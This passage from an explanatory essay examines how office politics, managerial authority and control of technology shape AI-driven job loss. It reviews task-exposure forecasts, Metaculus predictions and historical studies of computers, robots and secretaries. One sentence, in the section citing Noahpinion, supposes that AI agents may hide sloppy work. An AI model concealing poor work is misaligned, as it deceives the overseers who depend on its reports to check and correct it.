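The need for human authority implies that some managers will remain, but perhaps far fewer than there are now. Suppose ten managers each run a team and spend eight hours of a 40-hour week settling disputes. If AI takes over the rest of their work, 80 hours a week of disputes remain, enough work for two managers. If someone also has to spend four hours a week with each team to earn its trust, the total rises to 120 hours, so the need for authority would justify only three of the ten jobs.

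In William Blair's *The Work AI Cannot Reach*, Garicano describes a "robots-below" arrangement that he expects in parts of the economy, in which a star trader or consultant replaces the workers below with AI agents. He also imagines one radiologist at the top of a pyramid of agents, although he thinks cheap scans could raise demand enough to keep many radiologists employed. Ide and Talamàs (2023) model the more general case, in which AI agents can do routine work or handle the exceptions that less knowledgeable workers pass up. AI that handles exceptions would compete with managers who mainly contribute knowledge, but not with those who settle conflicts.

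Noahpinion predicts the opposite, arguing that people need to check whether AI output serves the company's purposes. Agents may misread a goal or hide sloppy work, and an AI checker may have its own biases. More output would then require more checking, which could raise middle managers' pay and even lead to a hiring boom. If so, a manager could direct only as many agents as he or she could check. The prediction depends on AI checkers improving more slowly than the agents they check, which is hard to forecast.

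Automation could also change the number of disputes. AI agents don't compete for promotions or envy each other's status, so a firm with fewer employees may need less arbitration. But the remaining employees will still compete for money and computing power, perhaps more fiercely if each can now run a large project.

HKU CAMO (2026), the Hong Kong research centre behind part of *Messy Jobs*, promotes the book by claiming that politics, relationships and judgment calls protect most human work. Garicano's own estimate is lower. According to Markus' Academy, he expects jobs based on authority, implementation and authenticity to keep a "double digit share of work", and most careers to depend instead on the strength of their bundles.

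### Whether AI decisions could gain standing

Garicano concedes that AI could "in principle" acquire the standing to make such decisions, but points out that company registries, professional licences and courts that can compel testimony took centuries to build, and that AI has no equivalents. A commenter on Silicon Continent replied that these institutions are products of policy, that several are already being adapted, and that a bundle is strong only until separating it becomes cheap. Garicano partly agrees. He told the Princeton audience that the real threat to workers is unbundling, which becomes more likely as coordination costs fall.

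AI may not need its own legal standing, because the company that uses it already has legal standing. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot, which the passenger couldn't have sued, was responsible for its own actions. Spinellis's *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* similarly treats delegation to an AI agent as a management decision like any other, which can be wise or unwise depending on the task and the controls. An insurer could also cover losses from an agent's mistakes if it could estimate how often those mistakes would happen.

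Compensation doesn't settle who takes the blame inside the firm, or whether the losers accept the decision. To make decisions easier to accept, a firm might let AI divide the budget under published rules and allow appeals to one executive. Some employees might prefer this to a boss with favourites. But the departments would fight over the rules, and whoever wrote them would be deciding who loses. The firm would still need someone with authority, though for a few large decisions a year instead of hundreds of small ones.

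### Whether the argument protects the manager's staff

The protection that authority gives a job mostly doesn't extend to the jobs below it. In Gans's model, the top job can survive while the role below it disappears, and Garicano's examples fit this pattern. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of accountants and auditors, who sign audits and carry legal responsibility, to grow by 5% by 2034, and the number of bookkeeping and similar clerks, who record transactions, to fall by 6%. Garicano also expects firms to hire fewer juniors, because AI now does the simple work that used to cover the cost of their training.

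Dealing with people isn't enough to protect a job either. In *May Your Job Be Messy*, the journalist Peter Coy reports Garicano's view that a kiosk could replace a front-desk receptionist because the work isn't intellectually demanding, even though every visitor wants something different.

Some staff share in the manager's authority. An assistant who knows which deans aren't speaking to each other, and has their trust, may prevent disputes that her boss would otherwise have to settle. Her job is productive, although a list of its tasks would show only calendars and emails. Firms also need future managers. Garicano warns that a company that stops hiring juniors may be short of experienced people eight or ten years later. That is a commercial reason to keep some juniors, but each company may hope that its competitors will do the training.

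Other staff may benefit from the manager's authority without contributing to it. Contracts leave open which posts to keep, so the manager often decides. If the vice provost is the only person all the deans trust to divide the research budget, his threat to resign if an idle assistant is cut also carries more weight.

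## What task-based displacement forecasts measure and leave out

The best-known estimates of AI's effect on jobs start from lists of tasks, which don't include a manager's power to decide which jobs to keep. Researchers take an official description of an occupation and use a stated rule to judge which of its tasks AI could do or substantially speed up. The share of tasks that qualify is the occupation's task exposure. Estimating job losses from exposure takes several more steps. The researchers have mostly said that they did not take those steps, but many readers have inferred job losses anyway.

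### Two early estimates

The most famous estimate comes from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), which put 47% of American employment in occupations at high risk of computerization. They used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks, skills and abilities in each occupation, based partly on surveys of workers.

Frey and Osborne, working with a group of machine learning researchers, read the descriptions of 70 occupations. They labeled an occupation 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 otherwise. They then fitted a statistical model that related these labels to nine O\*NET ratings of things machines were bad at, such as finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and persuasion. They used the model to estimate the probability of computerization for each of 702 occupations, and called those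 above 0.7 "high risk".

The model reproduced the hand labels well, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score means the researchers' judgments were consistent. It doesn't measure whether they were right, because employers hadn't yet automated most of these occupations.

The 47% is the share of workers whose occupation crossed the threshold, not the share who would lose their jobs. Frey and Osborne gave no date beyond "perhaps a decade or two", and wrote: "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They said they had left out wages, equipment prices, regulation and political activism, among other factors. They meant mainly public politics, but one of their examples comes close to organizational politics. In 2011, the British government scrapped a £12.7 billion project for electronic patient records after doctors resisted it.

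The method rated most office and administrative support workers at high risk, and most managers at low risk because their work requires so much social intelligence. It would therefore probably have rated the vice provost's assistant as replaceable and the vice provost as safe. It had no measure of whether he would refuse to replace her, or whether the university needed anyone in her post.

Ten years later, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated individual tasks instead of whole occupations. They wanted to know what large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could speed up. The material was 19,265 tasks and 2,087 broader work activities from O\*NET. The raters were the researchers themselves, people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and an early version of OpenAI's model GPT-4. They sorted the tasks into classes:

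- E0, no exposure: the language model would save little or no time, or would lower the quality.
- E1, direct exposure: the language model alone could cut the time by at least half, at the same quality.
- E2, exposure with extra software: the language model alone could not do this, but software built on top of it could.

The main measure for an occupation is

exposure = share of tasks in E1 + 0.5 × share of tasks in E2

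Suppose the assistant has ten equally important tasks, with four in E1, four in E2 and two in E0. Her exposure is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. It would be 0.4 if E2 counted for nothing and 0.8 if it counted in full.

The results depend heavily on the choice of weight. With the half weight, about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half. The share of workers with more than half of their tasks exposed was 3% when the human raters' E2 tasks counted for nothing and up to 49% when they counted in full. Much of the extra software that was hypothetical in 2023 now exists, so the high end of this range is probably the better guide to what AI can do today.

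A task counts as exposed if AI could help people do it faster. If a task takes half the time, the employer may need half as many people for it or may get twice as much done. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict which would happen or when employers would adopt the technology. They also questioned whether occupations can be broken down entirely into tasks, and warned that if such a breakdown doesn't reflect how most work is done, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

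The human raters and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating certain tasks. Some, such as meetings, would require several people to change their habits before AI could help. Others, such as making reservations, could already be automated with existing technology. If software could already book rooms in 2023 and a university still paid someone to do it, a more capable AI system doesn't remove the university's reason for keeping the work manual. The reason may be that the booking was bundled with other work or that someone wanted to keep the employee, and the task's exposure rating is the same in both cases.

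### Measures of actual use

Newer measures are based partly on what people already do with AI. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, introduced "observed exposure". They started with the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible and counted a task as covered if enough people used Claude for it at work. They gave full weight to tasks that Claude performed automatically and half weight to tasks where it helped a person. Each occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on them.

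The gap between the two measures was large. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covered 33%. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry workers had 67%. About 30% of workers had no coverage. Massenkoff and McCrory expected coverage to grow, so these figures may already be too low.

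The researchers suggested that use lags behind capability because of legal constraints, missing software, the need for a person to verify the output and "other hurdles". For example, a language model could help to authorize a prescription refill, but they had not seen anyone use Claude for it. A manager who doesn't want the savings could be another hurdle, but the measure would barely reflect this because it pools all of Claude's users. If thousands of offices let AI keep the calendar and one manager forbids it, the task still counts as covered for every administrative assistant.

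Observed exposure is weakly related to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections. Projected growth from 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 percentage points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure. The older measure, theoretical exposure, shows no such relationship when used alone. This is only mild support for observed exposure, because it compares one prediction with another, and the Bureau's past projections have added little to a straight-line extrapolation of earlier trends.

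For its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) combined usage records with a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. Respondents estimated how much of their work AI could already do entirely on its own, and their answers fell between observed and theoretical exposure. Over a third thought AI would be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year, although regular Claude users aren't typical workers.

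Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that managers mostly use Claude for other tasks. If the vice provost starts drafting his own letters with Claude, those sessions will probably be counted under a clerical occupation. The records will not show whether he still has an assistant or what she does now.

### Tests on real work

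OpenAI's GDPval takes a different approach, giving AI realistic tasks from a wide range of occupations and having experts judge the results. According to *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 had reached parity with industry experts on GDPval by February, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted. Epoch AI attributed this gap to benchmarks needing self-contained tasks that someone can score quickly and regularly, whereas real work is messier.

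The article's writer then tried AI agents on three tasks from their own job: rebuilding a complicated interactive website, writing an article about some survey data, and moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. None of the results was good enough to use, and the agents did worst on the last task, which was mostly copying and pasting. AI has improved a lot since February, so these failures are poor evidence of what it can do now.

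The article's argument about bottlenecks has held up better. Epoch AI's staff used to prepare for podcasts mainly by thinking up questions. If Claude becomes better at this than they are, the hard part will be asking good follow-up questions during the recording, and they will spend their time on that instead. So anyone who reduces a job to one task and predicts when AI will be able to do it is likely to predict the end of the job too early.

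This argument assumes that the employer has other useful work for the person. In a political job there may be none, in which case the worker can't shift the freed time to a bottleneck. Whether the job survives still depends on the patron.

People also disagree widely about what AI will be able to do. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked people how much of their current work AI will be able to do by 2030. More than half of Anthropic's staff answered 80% or higher, but only 5% of American workers did. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups seem to disagree mainly about AI's capability, and much less about how that capability leads to job losses.

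### From a capable system to a lost job

For AI to displace a worker, it has to be able to do the task more cheaply, the employer has to adopt it, it has to save people time, and someone has to cut jobs in response. The invented figures below show how AI can be capable of doing a large share of the work but eliminate a much smaller share of jobs.

| Step | Share of working hours that gets this far | Who measures or predicts it | What politics could do |
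|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do the task | 60% | Frey and Osborne; Eloundou and colleagues | Very little |
| AI is cheaper | 48% | Studies of cost | Make the person worth more to the boss than the work |
| The employer adopts it | 24% | Anthropic's observed exposure, roughly | Block the purchase, or bias the trial |
| People save time | 12% | Employers' own records | Hide the time, or fill it with extra checks |
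| The employer cuts posts | 9% | Metaculus and other employment forecasts | Keep the headcount, or use AI as an excuse to cut it |

In this example, the employer turns three-quarters of the saved time into job cuts. If managers defended their staff more successfully and only a quarter of the saved time led to cuts, the loss would be 3% instead of 9% with the same technology.

Physical work is the clearest case of work that machines can do but can't do cheaply. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Software for drafting letters costs far less than a robot, so price probably protects few office jobs.

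Adoption depends on what the employer expects to gain. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas imagines a firm that would have to spend $10 million to automate one task. If a worker does that task and 19 others that AI can't do, the firm would still need the worker after automating it. If that task is the last one that requires a person, automating it saves the whole wage, so the firm has a much stronger reason to invest. A commenter on the article pointed out that such a job could look safe for years and then disappear almost overnight.

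Office politics can remove the financial incentive to adopt automation software. If the vice provost will keep his assistants whatever happens, the software will add to the university's costs without reducing its payroll. A finance director who knows this may sensibly refuse to buy it. Low adoption could therefore result from political protection at a later stage, when jobs would be cut.

Even after adopting AI, people may save less time than expected. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to keep track of the agents, new work that a list of their old tasks would not have included.

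Whether an employer can cut a post also depends on how the saved time is distributed. If ten clerks each save four hours a week, the total equals one full-time post, but the employer can cut a post only if someone reorganizes the work of all ten. The clerks' manager would usually have to propose this.

Whether a productive job survives also depends on customer demand. Lower prices may bring in enough extra business to save the posts, as in the tax adviser's case, and Imas points out that a firm may even hire more people as a result. Nobody buys what the vice provost's assistant produces, so a forecaster can't use customer demand to predict what will happen to her post.

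The university could also abolish her post without completing any of the first four steps. A forecaster who follows the chain perfectly would miss this job loss, because it doesn't start with anything AI can do.

### Which forecasts already allow for delay

Frey and Osborne estimated only technical feasibility and said so, as did Eloundou and colleagues, so it would be unfair to criticize them for ignoring office politics. Sammartino concludes that forecasters will overstate displacement if they infer it from technical feasibility. This is a reasonable criticism of anyone who reads "47% at high risk" as "47% of jobs will go", but it applies to few of the published forecasts.

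People often misread exposure scores as forecasts of job loss. Imas describes how Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, spent a weekend making a dashboard that ranked occupations by their exposure to AI. The scores came from a language model and mostly reflected how digital each job was. The website carried a warning that they were not a serious forecast of which occupations would shrink, but people quickly spread the ranking on social media as if it were one.

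Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, conclude that exposure measures are best read as indicating potential for change. In their model, a worker in an exposed office job who is best at processing information can leave and take a pay cut, while a colleague in the same job who is better with customers stays and earns more. But the model assumes that workers earn what their skills are worth in production, so it doesn't apply to someone whose salary depends on a patron.

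Some forecasters do go all the way to the number of jobs. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* collects predictions about American employment from anyone who wants to register, including five people whom Metaculus has selected for their record of accuracy. On 5 December 2026, Metaculus gave these values for the change in employment since 2025:

| | 2030, median | 2035, median | 2035, middle half of the forecast |
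|---|---|---|---|
| All employment | −0.9% | −2.2% | −11.3% to +4.5% |
| General managers | −3.2% | −4.6% | −18.0% to +8.0% |
| Lawyers and law clerks | −0.5% | −5.2% | −19.0% to +7.8% |
| Financial specialists | −3.3% | −9.7% | −26.8% to +3.6% |
| Software developers | −6.7% | −10.4% | −31.8% to +4.9% |
| All employment, if AI stops improving on benchmarks | +0.9% | +0.7% | −5.2% to +6.0% |

When the hub opened, Metaculus reported an expected decline in employment of about 3% by 2035, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected growth of about 3%. The Metaculus forecast has since become slightly less pessimistic, but its range is still very wide, with a 25% chance that employment falls by more than 11%.

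These figures measure net employment, so they include new jobs as well as lost ones. A fall of 2% could mean that AI displaces 2% of workers, or that it displaces 15% and most of them find work that doesn't exist yet. The comparison with a world in which AI stops improving isolates part of AI's effect, although different numbers of people answered the two questions.

The forecasters allow for friction. In the reasons that Metaculus publishes, they mention slow adoption, new regulation, tasks that still need a person, and the years that new companies built around AI will need to displace older ones. One of them, Patrick Molgaard, points out that the number of photographic process workers took five years, from 2010 to 2015, to fall by half, even though digital cameras had made their work practically obsolete. Other forecasters expect "dark leisure", in which employees who finish early stay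 at work and do something else because they gain nothing by telling their employer.

The Metaculus forecasts therefore already include some of what Sammartino thinks forecasters miss, but we can't tell how much. The published reasons are mostly about institutions and technology, with little about managers who protect their staff. The list of occupations also omits secretaries and administrative assistants, among whom one would expect to find many of Graeber's flunkies. The closest category is general managers, and a fall in their numbers would include both useful and surplus managers.

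Other forecasters also expect AI capabilities to advance faster than job losses. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger et al., 2026) surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but only a small decline in labour force participation, about as large as demographic change alone would produce. Participation includes people looking for work as well as those with jobs, so it would not reflect many job losses.

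The consulting firm Forrester is somewhat more pessimistic in *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030*, but it argues that most current layoffs have financial causes and that AI is "just the scapegoat". It recalls that the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, has since increased its radiology staff by 55%. Forrester evidently didn't get its 6% by counting the tasks that AI can do.

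Forecasts that extrapolate from past employment include political jobs implicitly. If universities have kept surplus assistants through every previous improvement in office software, the historical figures include those assistants, and so does the projection. Such a forecast would be wrong about these jobs only if AI changes how well patrons can protect their staff.

### How large the error could be

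Suppose a forecaster does apply one rate of job loss to every job, and is right about all the jobs that aren't political. We can then work out how wrong the total could be. Let

- s be the share of jobs that employers keep for political reasons,
- f be the forecast rate of loss,
- q be the true rate of loss among political jobs.

The true loss is the loss among other jobs plus the loss among political ones:

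true loss = (1 − s) × f + s × q = f + s(q − f)

The forecast was f, so the error is s(q − f). The forecast is too high if q is lower than f, because political jobs then survive better than the forecaster assumed, and too low if q is higher than f.

Take a forecast that 20% of jobs will disappear:

| Share of jobs that are political (s) | True loss if no political jobs go (q = 0) | True loss if half of them go (q = 50%) |
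|---|---|---|
| 8% | 18.4% | 22.4% |
| 37% | 12.6% | 31.1% |

The two values of s come from the surveys of socially useless jobs and are only illustrative, because neither survey measured political jobs.

If 8% of jobs are political and all of them survive, the forecast would be off by only 1.6 percentage points, which is small next to the 16-point range that contains the middle half of Metaculus's forecast for 2035. If 37% are political, the error could equal or exceed the forecast itself. Sammartino's argument therefore depends on political jobs being very numerous as well as very well protected.

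The possible error is also larger in one direction than the other. If every political job is protected, the forecast is too high by s × f, the share of jobs that are political and were expected to go. If employers abolish every political job, the forecast is too low by s × (1 − f), the share that are political and were expected to stay. With f at 20% and s at 8%, the forecast can be at most 1.6 points too high, but up to 6.4 points too low. These limits don't show which error is more likely.

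Most forecasters use different rates for different occupations, and political jobs may be concentrated in occupations with high rates. The f inside the brackets should then be the rate the forecaster applied to political jobs. If the overall forecast is still 20%, but the forecaster expected 40% of political jobs to be lost because most are in offices, complete protection of those jobs would make the forecast 3.2 percentage points too high instead of 1.6.

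The formula also treats the number of political jobs as fixed, although a productive job can become political once software can do the work, as seems to have happened with the consultants at Simon's bank. Suppose the forecaster correctly predicts that AI can do a further 3% of all jobs, but managers keep the people in them anyway. With s at 8% and q at 50%, this lowers the true loss from 22.4% to 19.4%. The forecast of 20% is then close to the true loss, but only because two errors nearly cancel out.

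Finally, q counts every political job that disappears, including those the employer abolishes without a machine taking over the work. These losses shouldn't count as correct predictions for a forecast of displacement in the strict sense, although it may be impossible to separate them from the others in employment statistics.

### What feasibility says about q

Technical feasibility is weak evidence about q. Whether or not AI can do the assistant's tasks, the vice provost may keep her for show, which would make q low, or a new provost may review every post and abolish hers, which would make q high.

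Feasibility still makes a job more likely to be cut if its patron wants actual help, such as memos for a budget fight. It also gives an employer a respectable excuse for cuts that it could have made earlier. But the size of these effects depends on what patrons want and who can overrule them, and O\*NET has no ratings for either.

### Data that could estimate s and q

The best way to estimate s would be a random audit of vacancies that compares what departments deliver with and without a post. To estimate q, researchers would have to classify posts before AI arrives and then see which ones survive. If they classified them afterwards, they would be tempted to call every surviving post political and every abolished one productive.

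Part of the data already exists. Wilmers and colleagues used Anthropic's internal records to track the same employees' output as they adopted new AI tools, alongside changes in hiring. But Anthropic is a fast-growing company that sells AI, so it is probably one of the least likely places to find a typical surplus assistant. Similar records from an older university or bank would be more useful.

Comparing firms would also help. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, measured exposure to AI by firm, occupation and year from 2010 to 2023. Demand for labour later fell in the more exposed tasks, but when the exposure was concentrated in a few of an occupation's tasks, workers could move their effort to the others, which offset some of the loss. Researchers could check whether equally exposed departments lose fewer posts where managers' pay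 or grade depends on headcount, or where owners have less control. If they do, that would be evidence of political protection, even without classifying every post.

A large employer could estimate AI's effect by introducing it to departments in random order. Suppose that after three years, 40% of the political posts have disappeared in departments with AI, and 25% in departments still waiting for it. Then q is 40%, but AI accounts for only 15 percentage points. The other 25 would probably have disappeared anyway through reorganizations and retirements.

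Such a study would have to be large. If 8% of posts are political, an employer with 250 posts has only 20 political ones. If 8 of those 20 disappear, the estimate of q is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%. A forecast of 20% could therefore be right about political jobs or badly understate their losses. If AI were in use across 5,000 posts, 400 of them political, and the same share of political posts disappeared, the interval would be about 35–45%.

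## How earlier office technology changed the number of managers and staff

In 1958, the management researchers Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted in the Harvard Business Review that computers would greatly reduce the number of middle managers by the 1980s. They based this largely on what the technology could do, as many AI forecasters do now, and enough time has passed to check their prediction. If power inside an organization determines whose work is automated, the number of middle managers should also have depended on who controlled the computers.

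### The forecast and the boom

Leavitt and Whisler argued that middle managers mostly make routine decisions and carry information between the top of a company and the people running its operations, and that top managers could bypass them once computers could do this work. People who shared this view expected organizations to become hourglass-shaped, with some senior managers at the top, many clerks and supervisors at the bottom, and very few people in between.

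Drucker wrote in *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization* that a boom in middle management began just as predictions of its decline were becoming popular, and continued for twenty years. He wrote in *Slimming Management's Midriff* that middle management in many companies had been growing three or four times faster than sales. Yet in 1988 he forecast that American companies would cut their middle managers by more than 60% within a decade. But according to Dawn's *Rise of the managers* (2016), the number of American managers, supervisors and their support staff grew by 90% between 1983 and 2014, while total employment grew by about 45%.

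Companies may have needed more managers to handle new products and regulations, and some employers may simply have given more people the title, so the growth in their number doesn't prove that managers protected each other. A better test is to compare organizations that had similar technology but different people in charge of it.

### Who controlled the computers

*The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 1993) reviewed 16 earlier studies. Seven suggested that computers reduced the number of middle managers, and nine suggested an increase. For example, interviews at 19 insurance companies found that computers had removed levels of management, while a shoe manufacturer ended up with 17% fewer clerks and over 22% more managers. The studies rarely defined "middle manager" clearly, which may explain some of the disagreement.

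Pinsonneault and Kraemer thought the rest came from who chose the systems. Top managers can save money by replacing middle managers with software. They also get information without relying on people who might withhold or slant it. Middle managers have the opposite interest, because their prestige and pay depend largely on the size of the units they run. If they control computing, they can use a new system as a reason to hire technical staff, or choose one that creates more work for their unit.

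The content of the job matters too. Where the top makes most of the decisions, middle managers mainly apply rules and pass on information, and a computer can do much of that. Where middle managers make difficult decisions themselves, it can take over only a small part of their work. Combining the two conditions gives four predictions for the number of middle managers:

| | Top managers control computing | Middle managers control computing |
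|---|---|---|
| Top managers make most other decisions | Large fall | Small rise |
| Middle managers make many other decisions | Small fall | Large rise |

The small rise in the number of managers is the one prediction that a forecast based on feasibility would miss. Their work is easy to automate, but they choose the software, so their numbers still grow.

Pinsonneault and Kraemer then studied a gas distributor, which they called Energy Inc., where vice-presidents had to approve all major decisions. Between 1988 and 1991, the company cut its middle managers from 173 to 155 while its total staff grew from 1,318 to 1,397. In one department, a new system gave the head direct access to manufacturing data that middle managers in the appliance section had handled. Two years later, the company laid those managers off.

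But most of the software that made the cuts possible was already running before 1986, when the government opened the gas market to competition. Until then, Energy Inc. had more than 95% of the market and rapidly rising profits. Its top managers used the software to cut jobs only after profits fell. This is also a single company, which the researchers picked because it was centralized, so it can't show what would have happened if middle managers had controlled the computers.

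A later survey of 155 city governments does allow that comparison. Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1997), in *Middle Management Downsizing*, found that greater computer use was associated with fewer middle managers in cities with centralized authority and more in cities with decentralized authority. This is the best evidence that control of a technology affects whose posts it removes, but it is still a correlation. Some city managers who keep decisions to themselves may also favor both computers and small staffs.

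### Two cities over ten years

Following the same organization over time avoids some of this problem. Pinsonneault and Kraemer (2002) conducted 73 interviews in two Californian cities between 1985 and 1995 for *Exploring the Role of Information Technology in Organizational Downsizing*. In the city they called New City, the head of computing reported directly to the city manager throughout the period.

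| New City | 1985 | 1990 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer applications in use | 105 | 128 | 138 |
| Middle managers | 88 | 113 | 69 |
| Operations employees | 506 | 674 | 490 |

The number of middle managers rose by 28% in the first five years despite central control, while the city's revenue was growing. The increase was largest in departments that served other departments rather than the public, which went from 32 middle managers to 51. Then a recession and state funding cuts reduced revenue, and the city lost 39% of its middle managers in five years. The city manager said, "I used downsizing because I had no other option anymore."

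Computers did affect how the city made the cuts. A new budgeting system let the city manager watch each department's spending directly and helped eliminate two positions. The second city, Old City, invested much less in computing. It also cut staff when its revenue fell, but spread the cuts across all departments instead of choosing where they would do the least harm. Pinsonneault and Kraemer concluded that computers made downsizing easier but did not cause it.

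If AI follows the same pattern, the job of a vice provost's assistant depends partly on whether the vice provost or the finance director chooses the software. Even a finance director who could replace the assistant may wait until the university is short of money.

### How accountants resisted a shared database

People who don't get to choose a system can still obstruct it. The best-known account is *Power, Politics and MIS Implementation* (Markus, 1980), a paper on management information systems (MIS), the software that collects data for managers. It reconstructs the history of a financial system at the Golden Triangle Corporation, a chemical and energy company.

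Before the system, accountants in each division kept their records however they liked and sent head office a summary, so they could explain anything unusual before their general manager or head office saw it. Howard, the head of corporate accounting, had little authority over the divisions and suspected them of hiding things. He was also on bad terms with the controller of the chemical divisions, who supplied his data.

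Howard's department came up with the idea for a new system around 1971, and the next year it bought a software package that would have let each division keep its own database. Over more than two years, the design team changed the package so that every transaction went into a single database that head office controlled. The team included nobody from the divisions and didn't involve their accountants until 1974, when it asked them to start setting up the data.

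The largest division began using the system in January 1975. That October, one of its accountants wrote a memo complaining that the system had brought no benefit except more detail, and the company set up a study team. Another division kept using its old ledgers alongside the new system, which doubled the work of recording data. Whenever the two differed, the division insisted that the ledgers were right. This lasted two years, until someone carried the ledgers away. After a second angry memo, the company formed a task force that discussed scrapping the system. The company disbanded the task force in March 1978, before it reached a decision.

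The accountants had good reason to complain about the system, which often broke down and produced reports late. But the company had fixed most of these problems by March 1978, and the divisions were still resisting a year later. They accepted the system for taxes and balance sheets, but not for analysing the profits of individual products, as head office also wanted. They wanted to keep that analysis under their own control.

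The accountants may instead have resented not being consulted, but Markus's second case makes this less convincing as a general explanation for resistance. Headquarters at a manufacturer with two interdependent plants invited both to help design a production control system. One plant stood to gain information about the other's delays and took part enthusiastically. The other, which would have come under closer scrutiny, showed little interest in the design, then kept using its old system and let its data in the new one go out of date. Its production controllers accepted the new system in 1979, when business picked up and they could no longer keep track of all the orders in their heads.

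Markus described the evidence from the two cases as "little more than suggestive". The published version, *Power, politics, and MIS implementation* (1983), argues that the interaction between a system's design and the organization around it explains resistance better than stubborn people or bad design do.

Neither dispute was mainly about cutting jobs, but the duplicate ledgers show how a fight over control can create work. If head office was right about its own figures, two years of extra bookkeeping added nothing to the company's output, though the accountants would have looked busy in any count of tasks. Markus also expected people to resist less when they lose power to a superior than when they lose it to a department of equal rank. A finance department that tries to impose AI on other departments may therefore meet more resistance than a manager who imposes it on subordinates.

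### Robots and managers in Canadian firms

In factories, managers seem to have been less successful at protecting their jobs. *The Robot Revolution* (Dixon, Hong and Wu, 2021) studied Canadian firms that bought robots. Canada makes hardly any robots, so customs records show which firms have them. The researchers linked these records to tax data on about 169,000 firms and a survey of nearly 4,000 workplaces, as described in *The Employment Consequences of Robots* (Dixon, 2020), the Statistics Canada version of the study.

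Doubling a firm's stock of robots was associated with about 1% more employees but about 5% fewer managers. In workplaces with robots, the number of managers in 2006 was 53% of its 2001 level, compared with 95% in other workplaces. That gap can't be attributed to robots alone, because it isn't adjusted for other differences between the workplaces. The 5% estimate is adjusted for some of these differences, such as revenue.

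Wu told Knowledge at Wharton that robots make fewer errors than people and that the technology generates its own reports, so managers have less to check. The firms also employed fewer workers with mid-level skills, which changed the kind of supervision they needed. After buying robots, they gave more weight to quality but not to cutting labour costs. So the managers they lost had probably been doing useful work until it was no longer needed. The firms were growing and might have been able to keep these managers anyway, as Parkinson would have expected, but many of the posts disappeared.

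Managers in these firms also lost authority. Decisions about production technology moved up to owners or headquarters, and decisions about training moved down to other employees. This fits the idea that managers who don't choose the machines can't use them to protect their jobs. But Dixon and colleagues don't show that the loss of authority came first. Robots may have made the managers less necessary, and the owners may then have taken over their decisions.

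### Secretaries and typists

A personal secretary was one of the clearest marks of rank in a twentieth-century office, but most secretaries also did a lot of necessary work. The number of American women working as stenographers, typists or secretaries grew from about 1.5 million in 1950 to 2.7 million in 1965. Leon (1982), writing for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, listed secretaries among the 20 occupations that accounted for almost half of all job growth between 1972 and 1980.

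The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports that the number of American secretaries and administrative assistants fell 40%, from about 3.5 million in 2004 to 2.1 million in 2024. The Census Bureau's *Administrative Professionals Day Recognizes 2% of U.S. Workforce* (2022) gives a smaller fall for women who held such jobs full-time all year, from over 2.4 million in 2000 to 2.0 million in 2019.

The number of executive secretaries fell by 63% between 2000 and 2021, to 508,000. They worked for the most powerful people, so they should have been the safest if status protected these jobs. Some of them may only have changed job titles, but this probably does not explain most of the fall.

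*The Vanishing Executive Assistant*, a 2020 Wall Street Journal article, explains that a new generation of leaders was content to book their own flights and schedule their own meetings. Companies were glad to save the money, and moved some of the remaining positions to cheaper parts of the country. The losses attracted little attention because they came a few at a time. Better software made it easier to do without a secretary, but bosses also had to stop minding not having one. Employment figures can't separate the effects of these two changes.

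The figures also don't distinguish secretaries who typed all day from those who were there mainly for show. Most of the lost jobs probably involved a lot of real work that software or the bosses themselves took over. Their disappearance suggests that few employers would pay a whole salary just for the status of having a secretary. It is weaker evidence about assistants who never had much of that work to begin with.

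The official counts don't record the rank of an assistant's boss, so the only evidence of who kept an assistant comes from individual cases, mostly near the top of organizations. In *The CEO who vowed to ‘fire anyone who doesn’t use AI’*, Savage (2026) reports that the chief executive says AI can't replace her own executive assistant. She may well be right, since a good assistant does much more than type. But she also has the power to exempt her assistant from a policy she applies to everyone else, and an outsider can't tell which reason matters more.

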